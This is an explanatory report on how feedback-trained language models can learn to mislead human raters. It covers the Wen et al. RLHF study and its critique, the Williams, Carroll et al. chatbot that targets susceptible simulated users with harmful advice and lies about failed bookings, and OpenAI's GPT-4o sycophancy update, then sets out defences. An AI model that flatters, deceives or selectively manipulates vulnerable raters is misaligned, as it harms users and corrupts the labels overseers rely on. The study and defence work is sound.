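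GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge in these tests and the model that selected the arguments, so the selection favoured arguments likely to persuade this particular judge. When a different model chose the debaters' arguments, the judge was less accurate and the benefit of more skilful debaters was less clear. Human raters vary more, and a developer would have only an imperfect model of what convinces them. The tests show that selecting for agreement can make labels worse, but they don't measure how much worse human raters' labels would become.

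### Fixed outputs can mislead raters too

A model can learn to mislead raters without talking to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and its supporting argument. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither could question the model.

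After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The table shows the false positive rate, or how often people approved a wrong output. To make the comparison fair, it covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
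| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness does not seem to explain the increase. The readers used their full three minutes before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and that its faulty programs were harder to read. They also trained a model on whether its outputs were actually correct, and it gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

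In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may largely explain many of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and made it too easy for a model to earn a high reward without doing the task well. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

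The increases in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF would do. But people approved more wrong outputs after the training, whatever the cause, so the experiment still suggests what a badly flawed reward can produce. It also resembles paid rating more than the political conversations did, because people earned money for finding the right answer. They judged finished texts, so the result is evidence against the idea that a fixed format is safe in itself.

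### Treating susceptible people differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its output. It can learn what works on raters in general, but it can't exploit one person's weaknesses. The paper makes an exception for a rater who talks to the model, because the conversation contains information about that person.

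Their experiments show what a model might do with such information. They trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users discussed personal problems, and some gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the chatbot learned to identify them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

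A simple calculation shows why training can produce this pattern. Suppose bad advice gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. Giving it to everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% would gain an average of 0.02. Training can reinforce this selective behavior even though the gain is small.

Such behaviour is hard to catch with random checks. If 2% of sessions involve a susceptible rater, an auditor who reads 50 sessions at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). In a team of 50 raters, one person could account for that 2%, so auditors should check some sessions from every rater.

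The countermeasures that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did, however, improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking at all.

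These findings can be consistent with the small effect of personal information in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, because a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. No method of tailoring in those experiments added more than one point on average, including a reward model trained to choose replies using participants' personal data. If tailoring shifted 2% of participants by an extra 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.4 points.

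The simulated users also differed from paid raters in that they rated conversations about their own problems, whereas a paid rater judges someone else's text against instructions. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbot on real people, partly for ethical reasons. Their results show that training can lead a model to treat susceptible people differently when it can recognise them. It is not known how many paid raters would be susceptible.

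### User feedback and GPT-4o

OpenAI saw a related problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

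OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in more detail that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

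OpenAI's tests had not revealed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. A developer that judges an assistant by how much raters like it could make the same mistake.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. Paid raters should also be harder to flatter, because they have instructions to follow and usually no personal stake in the answer. But in a free-form dialogue, the assistant replies to the rater's own questions and opinions, as it does with a ChatGPT user. If Omar says he prefers Summary A and later rates the assistant for helpfulness, his rating may reward it for agreeing with him.

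### Defences

**Known-answer items.** Developers can mix outputs with known errors into raters' ordinary work and track how often raters approve them. A developer would need about 65 such outputs before training and 65 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase as large as the one from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 each time. Developers should also check each rater's results, since a few susceptible raters may hardly affect the average. As with the randomly drawn checks in a set protocol, the model must not be able to recognise the test items.

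If the assistant is a different model from the answer model and is never trained on the labels, it isn't rewarded for persuading raters to approve an answer. But the answer model can still learn to exploit the assistant's weaknesses. If the assistant regularly overlooks invented dates, raters will approve more summaries that contain them, and the answer model will learn to produce more of them. This is easier when the assistant stays the same, because its weaknesses don't change. A model that writes fixed critiques has the same problem. Developers can look for new kinds of error after each round of training and change the assistant if it misses them.

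An assistant from another developer may have different blind spots, but the developer using it must still find out what its training rewarded. An assistant trained on other users' ratings may flatter raters even if it was never trained on their labels.

A second rater could redo Lena's label using only the two summaries and the article, without seeing her conversation with the assistant. If first and second raters disagree more often as training continues, the assistant may be influencing the labels. Some disagreement is normal, so developers need to measure it before training starts.

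The second rater must be able to search the whole source, because if the assistant chose the evidence, it may have left out the decisive passage, as the dishonest consultants did. A second rating can't remove the influence of a misleading summary, because both raters read it. A random sample of items would be enough to show whether disagreement is growing.

Wen and colleagues' results from training a model on correctness are encouraging, but this required an answer key for every question, and a developer with a complete answer key would have little need for raters. In practice, a developer would reward the assistant for accuracy on a limited set of items with known answers, then use it to help raters with other items, including comparisons that depend partly on taste.

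The choice of known-answer items matters too. In the table at the start of this section, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and the one that volunteers contrary evidence produces the most accurate labels. If the developer used easier items, on which the assistant was right 98% of the time, the more persuasive assistant would score higher:

more persuasive: (0.98 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.30) ≈ 94%

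volunteers contrary evidence: (0.98 × 0.90) + (0.02 × 0.80) ≈ 90%

Training would then favour the persuasive assistant, which would also talk raters into accepting its mistakes on harder items. The developer should therefore include many items that the assistant gets wrong and keep adding new ones as it improves.
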